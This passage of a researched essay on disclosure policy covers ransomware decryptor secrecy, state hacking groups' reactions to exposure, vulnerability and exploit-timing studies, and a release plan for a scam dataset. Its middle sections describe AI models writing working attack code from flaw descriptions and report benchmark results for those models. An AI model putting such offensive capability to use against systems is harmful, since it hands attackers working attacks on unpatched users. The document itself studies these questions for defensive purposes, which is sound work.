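In July 2021 a gang called BlackMatter appeared, with software almost identical to DarkSide's last version. Emsisoft considers BlackMatter the same operation under a new name. A later change to the software introduced a new fault, and this time Emsisoft kept the fault secret. Emsisoft offered help through police forces, national computer emergency teams and other companies, and says many victims avoided tens of millions of dollars in demands.

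Emsisoft still missed some victims. In September somebody leaked one victim's ransom note, which contained a private link for negotiating with the gang. Outsiders used the link to send insults, so the gang restricted access to its site, and Emsisoft lost one of its best ways of finding victims. The gang then repaired the fault, several weeks before Emsisoft told the story in October.

Keeping the fault secret did not make it last very long. The first version that Emsisoft obtained, on 31 July, did not have the fault, so it lasted little more than two months at most. DarkSide's fault may have lasted almost as long, if it began in November, but researchers did not know about it for the first few weeks, and after that the gang was on holiday.

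Researchers kept their work on the Zeppelin ransomware secret for much longer. KrebsOnSecurity reports that soon after the ransomware appeared in December 2019, Unit 221B, a security firm in New Jersey, found a way to recover files. The firm avoided advertising this, and the FBI referred victims to it. One manufacturer had stalled its attackers for two weeks in 2020 and was about to pay when an FBI agent called to say that someone could unlock the files.

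Unit 221B helped nearly two dozen organisations before it published its work in November 2022. By then the gang appeared to have gradually stopped spreading the ransomware, possibly because victims were recovering without paying. But the firm had helped less than one organisation a month over two and a half years, and gangs also stop for other reasons. Recovery also required the firm's specialists and donated computing power, so a public download may not have been possible.

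| Ransomware | How researchers used the fault | What the gang did | Victims helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoDefense, 2014 | Quiet help, until Symantec's post | Released a corrected version within 24 hours | At least 350 computers |
| Zeppelin, 2019–2022 | Quiet help through the FBI | Faded gradually | Nearly two dozen organisations |
| DarkSide, 2020–2021 | Quiet help, then Bitdefender's public tool | Announced a repair the next day | More than a dozen directly through Bitdefender |
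| BlackMatter, 2021 | Quiet help through police and companies | Repaired the fault within about two months | "Numerous" |

These cases are consistent with the view that publicity makes gangs repair their mistakes faster. DarkSide and BlackMatter are the most useful pair to compare, because much the same people probably ran both. But the choice of which fault to announce was not random, the two faults were different, and a gang whose mistake had already been exposed once may have checked its software more carefully. The figures come from the companies that chose each approach, and none of the figures shows what share of victims got help.

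Gangs also vary widely in how long they take to find their own mistakes. Brett Callow of Emsisoft told TechTarget, in *Emsisoft cracked BlackMatter ransomware, recovered victims' data*, that it takes them anywhere from hours to months. Criminals who buy ransomware for a one-time fee may keep using a faulty version for years. The difference in timing between two cases is therefore weak evidence of an announcement's effect, and DarkSide's own note is better evidence.

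Whether a public tool or quiet outreach helps more victims depends partly on the share of victims each reaches and how long the fault survives. Suppose a hypothetical gang has 40 victims whose files are still locked, and it attacks ten more each week. A public tool reaches 60% of the 40, or 24 victims, and the gang repairs the fault the next day. Quiet outreach reaches only 20%, so it helps eight of the existing victims and two new ones a week. It helps more victims than the public tool only if the fault survives for more than eight weeks. If quiet outreach reaches 40%, the fault has to survive for just over two weeks. Nobody has published the share of victims that quiet outreach reached for any of these gangs.

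Researchers can also help victims privately before publishing a tool. Gen Digital, which owns the antivirus brand Avast, worked with police to help victims of the FunkSec gang. Security Affairs' *Researchers released a decryptor for the FunkSec ransomware* reports that the company released its tool to everyone only when it considered the ransomware dead. The gang had listed 113 victims, the last in March 2025. After the release, anyone who had kept the locked files could recover them, but it came too late to help victims who had already paid.

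On 1 December 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры требуют деньги, F6 возвращает файлы бесплатно* that the Russian security company F6 had found a way to unlock files encrypted by the newer HScript ransomware less than a month after it appeared, and was unlocking them for free. If the gang soon changes its software, the date of the change could be compared with the date of the announcement, as with DarkSide.

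### APT1 after Mandiant's report

Spies have also reacted to publication. On 18 February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it called APT1 and linked to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant (2013) described the group's tools, methods and attacks on nearly 150 victims over seven years. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical signals, such as web domains, network addresses and file hashes, that defenders could search for.

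According to *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a presentation by a Mandiant employee, APT1 stopped using some domains the next day, changed registration records, removed tools from hacked computers and installed new ways back in. Three months later, Mandiant told CRN that APT1 had abandoned the vast majority of the infrastructure in the report but was still active, with new tools.

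Mandiant later tried to measure the interruption by counting connections between hacked computers and the servers that controlled them, and comparing the group's activity in 2013 with the previous three years. SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) reports that APT1 took about 160 days to resume normal operations, and APT12, a second Chinese group, took about 150. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant* dates both groups' return to about 22 July, which also implies a pause of around five months.

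This comparison is stronger than anything available for DarkSide, but the report may not explain the whole pause. Mandiant could count only the connections it could see, and a group that moves to new servers becomes harder to see. Essner acknowledges that public disclosure makes detection more difficult. APT12, which the *New York Times* had exposed in January, also paused. That could mean that Chinese officials ordered several groups to be careful, or that both groups were responding to the wider political attention. Mandiant's own accounts conflict. In May 2013 it said its report had not directly affected other groups, but Essner's slides describe all the suspected Chinese groups as reacting together.

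According to Essner, the group changed only the parts of its operation that Mandiant's report had disclosed, and the signals that Mandiant had withheld stayed the same. Mandiant did not pick the withheld signals at random, so they may have differed from the disclosed ones in other ways. Still, the contrast suggests that the group was responding to the details in the report as well as to the publicity.

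Essner reports that the groups eventually returned to normal activity, with the same targets and methods. Three years after the APT1 report, FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, described a smaller but more focused Chinese threat. Its report, *Red Line Drawn* (2016), attributes the change to several causes, including public exposure and President Xi's military and political initiatives.

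### Different reactions in 2025

COLDRIVER, a Russian state-sponsored group, replaced its tools even faster than APT1. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that the group was using new malware five days after Google exposed its old malware in May 2025. Google has not seen the old malware since. The group seems to have rushed, because Google saw one clumsy replacement program only twice before the group abandoned it. It kept a similar trick for getting people to install the malware, a fake test to prove they were human. Google does not know how long the new malware had been in development, so the group may have planned part of the change before Google exposed the old malware.

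Operators linked to North Korea read about themselves just as closely but changed much less. They pose as recruiters, mostly to people who work with cryptocurrency, and trick applicants into installing malware during a fake skills test. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion report in *Contagious Interview* that the operators opened accounts with Validin, an internet intelligence service, within about a day after it published a blog post on a related group in March 2025. Validin left one account open to watch them.

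The logs show that the operators looked up their own websites, sometimes less than an hour after the sites' names appeared on a public list. They also checked new domain names before buying them, much as malware developers used AVCheck. But after searching for a title that several of their fake sites shared, they changed it on one site and left it on others. They usually replaced a site only after a service provider had taken it down. Records from a few of their servers show that the scheme affected more than 230 people in the first three months of 2025.

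Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that new websites were cheaper than a thorough redesign, and that teams competing to meet earnings quotas protected only their own sites. The offenders read a public list but made little use of it. The researchers published their own list of signals even though they expected the operators to adapt, because they thought the public's need for the information outweighed that risk. They also kept other ways of tracking the group.

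### Describing a method and revealing a mistake

It is useful for the publisher of a catalogue to ask how quickly an offender could correct what an entry reveals, and what the offender would lose in the process. DarkSide could repair its keys in a day and lose nothing. APT1 could abandon its servers in a day, but it needed months to return to normal and kept the same methods. With flaws in ordinary software, defenders must make the repair.

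Scam catalogues mostly describe methods, which are harder for scammers to give up than mistakes. A parcel scammer who reads that fake courier messages ask for a small fee cannot remove the fee without losing the income. The scammer can change the wording or the brand, but still has to reach people, persuade them and collect the money. If analysts noticed the same misspelt street name on every fake page made by one gang, they could use it to find new pages as soon as they appeared, until somebody published it and the gang corrected the spelling. The gang might not bother, as the North Korean operators often did not, but the publisher can't rely on that.

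Withholding a gang's mistakes doesn't stop newcomers from learning its method, so a publisher still has to decide how much of the method to explain. One record can contain both a method and a mistake. A publisher documenting the parcel scam could describe the fee and the fake courier page to the public, share the misspelling with banks and phone companies under an AMBER label, and publish it after the gang has corrected it or disappeared. Decryption tools are a harder case because victims need to know the mistake exists to get their files back. Victims of the parcel scam don't need to know about the misspelling, so there is much less reason to publish it early.

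## Published software flaws and attack code

DarkSide only had to fix its own software. The maker of an ordinary product such as a web browser has to write a fix and get every customer to install it, and attackers can read about the flaw in the meantime. Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to publish and when. They have better data on the question than scam researchers do, because they give each flaw a number and a date and can count the attacks that use it.

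### How researchers number and date flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do things the owner did not intend, such as reading other people's files. A patch is an update that corrects the mistake. Attack code, which specialists call an exploit, is a program that uses the vulnerability, either to prove that it is real or to break in.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to prepare a patch before the details become public. An organisation in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives the flaw an identifier, and a free public list records the publication date and the products affected.

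Suppose a flaw in a file-transfer program gets its CVE identifier in January. The maker announces it with a patch on 10 March, a researcher posts attack code on 14 March, and a security company's sensors first see an attack on 2 April. Because everyone uses the same identifier, someone studying the flaw can combine these dates and compare attacks before and after each event. Most known flaws have one. Kenna Security, which helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, reported in *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) that about 95% of the flaws in its customers' systems had a CVE identifier.

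The dates are less reliable than the numbers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws that attackers had used and found a disclosure date for 98% of them but a dated patch for only 15.7%. For about two-thirds, the earliest evidence of an attack was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. The US government's catalogue, for example, listed 287 flaws on its first day. One of the researchers' collection programs had also recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, which produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. This error would have made attacks seem to begin as soon as code was published, but the researchers found it because they had kept the source of every date.

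### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects attacks is *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), which used data from 11 million computers running products from the security company Symantec. Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly disclosed flaws, used Symantec's virus descriptions to identify malware that exploited them, and searched records of what people had downloaded for the hashes of the malicious files. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had used the flaw while it was still secret, which is known as a zero-day attack.

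"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks using each flaw increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

People usually quote the top of that range, a 100,000-fold increase. The figure is that high partly because most zero-day attacks hit only a few computers, so there were few attacks to begin with. An increase from three attacks to 300,000 is a serious problem, but at the bottom of the range the same three would become only six. Antivirus companies could also recognise the malware by the time of the later attacks, so many of those probably failed, while the earlier victims had almost no defence.

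The study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Disclosure also tends to come with a patch, which attackers can study to find the flaw it fixes, so the increase cannot be attributed to the written description alone. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws, so the results show how an attack known to a few people can spread once it becomes public, but not what happens when a publisher reveals a flaw that no attacker was using.

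### Attack code that appears before the patch

Kenna and the research firm Cyentia Institute studied the order in which attack code and patches appear. The first report in their series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks increased five-fold when attack code came out. The sixth, in 2020, covered 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and that attackers had used. For each flaw, the analysts worked out how quickly attacks spread from the first organisation that detected one to the last. When attack code came out before the patch, attacks spread an average of 47 days earlier than when it came out after the patch.

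Kenna Security's press release *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) called this a 47-day head start for attackers. It added the caveat that published code could make recorded attacks start earlier without causing any attack to happen sooner. Security sensors recognise attacks by their signatures, which are patterns that analysts write, and published code makes a signature easier to write. Suppose attacks on a flaw begin in February. If published code lets a company write a signature in March, the first attack on record will be in March. Without the code, the signature might not be ready until May, and the same attacks would seem to have started two months later.

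Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) tested this explanation on almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Signatures arrived later when the code preceded the patch. Less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity fell on the day a signature came into use, so new signatures did not uncover a large number of attacks already under way. Organisations also took longer to fix their systems when the code came first, averaging 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first.

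The gap between the two groups had meanwhile grown from 47 days to 98. The analysts warned against giving either number much weight, because the gap widens over time and so will always be bigger in a longer study. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* described the 98 days as how long attackers outpace defenders, but the figure compares one group of attacks with another. On the more direct measure in the 2020 report, attackers were ahead of defenders for 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when the code came first.

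These results answer the detection caveat well, but Kenna Security tested only two other explanations for the shift, despite claiming to have ruled out all of them. Researchers sometimes publish attack code early because the software's maker has ignored their warnings, and such a maker may also have customers who are slow to update. Researchers may also write code because attacks have already begun. In the 2020 data, about a fifth of the first attacks came before any public code.

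The same doubts apply to the 2021 report's finding that, among flaws attackers used, those with published code saw almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without. Published code probably caused some of that difference, since criminals can copy it into their tools. But researchers also tend to write code for flaws that are easy to use or interesting to attackers, and sensors may be better at recognising attacks that copy public code. The reports do support the more modest conclusion that publishing attack code before the patch brought defenders no visible benefit, so a researcher who waits for the patch gives up very little.

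### Turning attack code into detection rules

Published attack code could help defenders more if they used it faster. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examines 45 flaws disclosed between 2019 and 2025. Three widely used collections of published rules for spotting attacks in a company's logs together covered only 37 of them. For 33 of those 37, attack code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. Analysts write the rules by hand, one flaw at a time.

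The team built a program called Encore to shorten the delay. Attack code has to contain the address it will request and the text it will send. The address, and sometimes the text, later appears in the victim's logs. Encore reads the code without running it, works out which traces the attack would leave on the victim's server, and turns them into a rule. In tests on logs of attacks that used different code, its rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws.

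For 12 flaws, Encore's rules matched the harmful content or what it did to the server, and they raised no alarms on 27,081 harmless requests. For the other 31, they could match only a request to the vulnerable page, so an analyst would have to check each match. These laboratory results suggest that defenders could start looking for attacks about three weeks sooner. They do not show that there would be fewer break-ins, because attackers can download the code on the same day.

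The benefit may not require public code. A researcher could give the code privately to a few security companies, which could publish only the detection rules. But the rules contained 136 specific values, such as addresses and fragments of text, and the flaws' public descriptions mentioned only five of them. A detection rule can therefore reveal much more about how to carry out an attack than the official description does.

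### What happened when disclosures doubled

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write attack code with little human help. Anthropic intended the programme, Project Glasswing, for defensive work on the members' own products and on open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the launch to study what happens to attacks when defenders suddenly publish many more flaws.

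Mosk compared disclosures by 13 Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic, with those by 267 Chinese firms over the six months before the launch and the six months after. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese firms since September 2025, so none of them could join later and distort the comparison. The method compares growth rates, so if the members' disclosures had tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half, the estimated effect of access to the model would be a doubling.

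The members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per member each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose the most. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the members' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by about two-thirds.

Mosk found that attackers used a smaller share of the disclosed flaws because members disclosed more, not because attackers used fewer. For example, if attackers use 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when members disclose 1,000 and about 0.6% when they disclose 2,200. Attackers used about 6.5 of the members' flaws a month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. Attackers did not know about most of the flaws that the model helped to find, and did not start using them afterwards.

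The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They are much smaller than the Glasswing members, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what researchers can publish. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules around the launch, but public data could not reveal flaws that the authorities kept secret. A bigger problem for measuring attacks is that evidence of them appears a median of 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products, compared with the same day for members' products. Only eight Chinese flaws in the study period had evidence of attacks within three months, compared with 59 for the members.

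Mosk therefore ran a second comparison with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The comparison ends in May 2026 because Anthropic widened access in June and some of those firms may have joined.

| | Compared with 267 Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in disclosures | About 120%, to September 2026 | About 40%, to May 2026 |
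| Share attacked within one month | Fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share attacked within three months | No clear change | Fell by about two-thirds, from 1.9% |
| Number attacked | Too few Chinese cases | No clear change |

The two comparisons point the same way, but each gives a clear result only for the period where the other does not, and Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive". Because few flaws were attacked, the data can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise or fall. The doubling of disclosures may not all be due to Mythos Preview, because the members had also been able to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 since February and the Chinese firms had not. When Mosk allowed for that, the rise attributed to Mythos Preview was closer to 60%.

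The study is still the best available evidence that publishing many more flaws need not lead to more attacks. It is consistent with the 2012 study because the two covered different kinds of flaw. Attackers already had the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied, and disclosure came before many people had a defence. The Glasswing members mostly published flaws that attackers had not found, usually with a patch. Published attack code for the members' flaws also rose by about two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China, without a clear rise in the number of flaws attacked. Mosk argues that attackers can handle only so many flaws and choose the most rewarding ones. If so, Kenna's 15-fold figure is less likely to be a simple effect of publishing code.

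A patch protects only the people who install it, and Mosk could not observe who did. In Kenna Security's 2020 data, organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their vulnerable machines. Members of Glasswing may therefore have created opportunities that attackers had not used within three months.

### Who got Mythos Preview and who did not

Glasswing restricted access to the tool, but the flaws it found went onto the same public list as any others. Members gained most directly, as their security teams went from finding about four published flaws a month each to 32. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Chinese and Russian firms still had no access, nor did independent researchers, who search other companies' products for flaws and earn rewards for reporting them.

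Those researchers suddenly had to compete with companies that had a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had been credited with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' products reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in products from other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no more likely to stop working. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Because a typical researcher finds few flaws, the decline amounts to about one fewer in members' products every two years. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, as outside reports to the members roughly tripled.

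If the move to other products is real, some of the benefit reached companies that had no access, though it does not help everyone equally. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They thought it sensible to start with the largest software makers, but wanted access for academics and for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems, where Anthropic's engineers know less. The developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

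Schneier and Lie also complained that Anthropic had published its successes without saying how often the model was wrong. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May. Independent firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. These figures come from the company and cover only the flaws that had been checked.

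Disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 members. Anthropic has since begun shifting its support towards disclosure and fixes. The unpublished flaws form a large, sensitive catalogue, and attackers with a similar model could find many of them. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones at cyber tasks. On that evidence, restricting the tool gave members a head start of months.

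### From a written description to a working attack

Coordinated disclosure rests on the assumption that a written description is much less dangerous than attack code, because turning one into the other takes skill and time. AI models are weakening that assumption. In 2024 Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois gave an AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, a set of 15 publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the agent exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5, open models and ordinary scanning programs exploited none. Kang's group found that the agent's success rate dropped to 7% without the written descriptions. The difference of 80 percentage points directly measures how much the descriptions helped the agent, though from only 15 flaws.

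Later tests used harder flaws. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview produced working attack code for 157 of the 898 real flaws in one collection, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120. On ExploitBench, a US government test that measures the share of attack goals a model achieves, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the best Chinese model 21.4. These models all date from the first half of 2026, so current ones probably do better. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes training models further to write attack code from a flaw's CVE record. There is less research on defence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists six papers on agents that write attack code from descriptions and one on agents that analyse existing attack code to help defenders.

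It is harder to tell whether criminals now attack faster after a disclosure. Researchers who tracked 138 flaws from 2023 estimated an average of five days between disclosure or patch and first attack, which was already short. In Mosk's data, only five of the members' flaws from the launch period were first attacked in the three months after disclosure, too few to show a trend. The laboratory results are still a good reason not to rely only on withholding attack code. A detailed description may give a capable model most of the information required to write the code, as Trend Micro's report did when Flores and colleagues gave it to a coding tool.

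### What carries over to scams

A patch permanently protects a computer from an attack, whoever attempts it, but there is no equivalent fix for people. Warnings made listeners more suspicious in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but they would probably leave some people vulnerable to the next call. Coordinated disclosure also requires notifying someone who can fix the problem within 90 days, and for most scams no such person exists.

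Some scams depend on a fault that a company can fix. If callers can take over a bank account by giving the owner's date of birth, a researcher can tell the bank, wait for it to change the procedure and then publish. The evidence on software supports that order. If a scheme relies only on fear or trust, waiting won't make publication safe, so the publisher has to decide on other grounds.

The contrast between the 2012 study and Glasswing suggests asking how many offenders already use a scheme. A parcel scam that thousands of people run can't spread much further, but a new trick that one gang uses is more like a zero-day flaw, and a public description could pass it to many others while banks are still learning to recognise it. Scammers, like attackers, have limited time, so they may ignore most entries in a long catalogue. The risk probably lies in a few unusual entries, which a publisher could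 withhold while releasing the rest.

Nobody can yet test these ideas on scams as Mosk did on software, because scams have no equivalent of CVE identifiers. A bank may record a fake courier text as payment fraud, a phone company as a parcel scam and a charity as impersonation. Their counts cannot be added together, and nobody can tell from them whether a particular scheme became more common after a catalogue described it. Sensors also record attacks on computers automatically, whereas scam figures depend on people noticing and reporting scams.

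Numbering scams would be harder than numbering flaws. A flaw belongs to specific versions of a product, but a parcel scam that switches to another courier could count as the same scheme or a new one. A group such as Canada's CSAFE could start with a few narrow schemes, number each one, and have its members report monthly counts for each number. It would also need to record when each scheme was first seen, when it was published, and the source of each date. Otherwise its list could repeat the error in the catalogues of exploited flaws, where the listing date is often used as the date the attacks began.

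## Working through a release decision for a new scam dataset

Someone with a new scam dataset has to decide what to release without good data on the effects, and two models from neighbouring fields can help. To see how, take an invented case. A consumer charity has collected 5,000 chats between scammers and their victims, which the victims handed over, and its staff have prepared six things from them:

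- a taxonomy, which names and describes the types of scam and the tactics
- 300 short excerpts with names, numbers and links masked
- the full transcripts
- success rates, meaning how often the victim paid when the scammer used each tactic
- detection rules, which partner banks and phone companies use to spot scams
- victim details, including names, contact details and losses.

### Swire's model: how long a secret defence lasts

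Computer security specialists say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarizes law professor Peter Swire's 2004 article on why experts disagree about secrecy, both can be right because disclosures differ in how much they help attackers and defenders. Swire named the four combinations of high and low help to each side.

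| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends partly on how well secrecy was working before. Swire (2001) compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model. The pit catches the first trespasser, but it becomes less useful if trespassers come often, learn from each attempt and tell one another where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places. A hidden camera stays useful longer, because a trespasser can pass it many times without noticing. But if the owner publishes the pictures, their angle may give away the camera's position.

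Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post on Swire's article, describes how secrecy helps little against attackers who can probe a system easily, and more when probing is difficult or impossible. A scammer can probe a phone company's text filter by sending a hundred versions of a message to their own phone for almost nothing and seeing which ones arrive. Secrecy protects a bank's payment checks better, because the scammer sees that a payment failed but not why, and may lose an account with each test.

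Critics doubted that Swire's categories would be easy to apply. In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list discussion with Swire, Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, so software never really faces a first attack. Swire replied that attackers can't always do this when the software runs on somebody else's system, as a bank's payment checks do. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. The charity has the same difficulty, since it does not know what scammers have already learned from one another.

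### Shevlane and Dafoe's model: whether defenders can use the knowledge

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. Other researchers objected, borrowing arguments from computer security that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that these arguments apply better to software flaws than to AI, and described what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

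An offender gains little from a publication if they would have worked out the knowledge anyway or heard it from other offenders. They also gain little if they never read it, can't follow it or lack something else the crime requires. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the publisher releases. Research insights help fairly capable people most, while ready-made code helps those with less skill. For the charity, this means a taxonomy leaves most of the work of running a scam to the reader, whereas a full transcript supplies much of it ready-made.

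When the charity estimates the counterfactual gain, it should subtract what scammers can already find, but not what others might publish later. Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five charities held similar chats and each published because it expected the others to, all five collections would come out without anyone having judged that this was wise.

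Besides knowing about an attack, defenders need an effective fix and an easy way to distribute it. Software patches usually provide both. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using a master key. Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, which works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up.

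Most scams exploit habits like these too, but a bank can delay suspicious payments for all its customers at once. The charity can therefore expect the most benefit from giving information to organisations that can act for many people, and should not assume that publishing more widely will protect proportionately more people.

### A recent argument against secrecy

Park and Park (2026) used game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* to study how honest and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine. Flaws found by honest hackers get fixed, while malicious hackers exploit or sell the ones they find.

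Suppose a flaw is worth $100,000 to a criminal and $10,000 to an honest researcher, and each has an even chance of finding it first. Examining a secretive company's system costs $20,000. The criminal expects to gain $30,000 (half of $100,000, minus the cost), while the researcher expects to lose $15,000, so only the criminal looks. If examining the system costs nothing, both look. Park and Park prove more generally that, with enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

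This matters most for the charity's detection rules, because outsiders might notice scams the rules miss or innocent chats they flag. The transcripts, by contrast, contain no flaw that somebody could fix before scammers exploit it. A gate can also reduce the work for approved researchers without reducing it for scammers, an option missing from a choice between open and closed systems. The evidence from software does not all favour openness either. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure of flaws than after limited disclosure.

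### What conferences require

The charity wants to describe its dataset in a research paper, so it also has to meet a conference's rules. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. One question is about safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as scraped datasets. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines or access restrictions, but recognises that effective safeguards are difficult and asks only for a "best faith effort". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two.

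Another question is whether the data and code are openly available. Authors may answer no, although NeurIPS can reject a paper for missing code if the code is central to the paper, as with a new benchmark. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, the Stanford study of disguised language, answered yes on safeguards and no on open data. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviews for conferences on language technology, also lists gated release and monitoring for misuse as ways to reduce harm.

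NeurIPS is much stricter about papers whose main contribution is a dataset. In the rules for its Evaluations and Datasets Track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to make their data public by the deadline for the final version. It allows gated access only as an exception, when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. Access must then go through an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, responds quickly and is guaranteed to last for many years. Authors may not use the exception to put data behind a data transfer agreement for other reasons, and NeurIPS can reject papers that misuse it. Authors may keep a private test set if the public part is the main contribution. In May 2026 NeurIPS also began requiring machine-readable information about each dataset's limitations and intended use.

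These conditions seem designed for medical data, which anyone who completes the training can apply to use. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre requires a signed licence from a university, so its data would probably not count as open to the public. The rule prevents authors from claiming credit for a dataset that nobody else can check, but it also pushes compilers of abuse data to publish too much or submit elsewhere.

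Security conferences make more allowance for dangerous material. USENIX, which runs a leading one, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include an appendix explaining how to get the data and code or why the authors can't provide them. It recognises that "licensing restrictions, adversarial risk, or harm to study subjects" may prevent authors from publishing some material, but it still wants them to show that material to reviewers in confidence if they can. Authors must publish whatever else they can before the paper is finally accepted.

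USENIX's 2026 rules were similar. USENIX gave interview transcripts and attack code for undisclosed flaws as examples of material that authors might have to withhold, and said it would reject papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason. Its *Ethics and open science policy* applied this rule even to conditionally accepted papers. For 2027, USENIX has made its ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages one. A charity that holds victims' chats should write one anyway.

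Other security conferences leave more to authors. For 2027 papers, IEEE lets authors choose which of three badges to seek, one each for material that is available, that works, and that reproduces the results. ACM CCS warns in its 2026 template that ethics board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough, and expects authors to think through the ethics themselves.

### A tier for each part

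The charity can now consider the six parts separately.

| Part | What scammers could gain | What defenders could gain | Release tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Little that police websites lack | Shared labels, better public advice | Public |
| Masked excerpts | Some wording | Examples for staff training | Public |
| Full transcripts | Complete scripts | Data to build and test detectors | On application |
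| Success rates by tactic | A shortlist of what works | Knowing which chats to interrupt first | Members only |
| Detection rules | Ways to avoid detection | Faster detection | Members only |
| Victim details | People to target again | Almost nothing | Internal |

The taxonomy is close to Swire's open source case. Publishing it also takes away the surprise that scammers rely on, because a fake courier message works best on somebody who has never heard of one. The charity should still hold back any scheme that appears in only a few chats until banks have had time to prepare for it.

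The excerpts need more than masking, because the scammer in a chat probably has a copy and could recognise a sentence and realise that the victim has reported the chat. The charity should choose common exchanges, reword any unusual details and ask the victims for permission.

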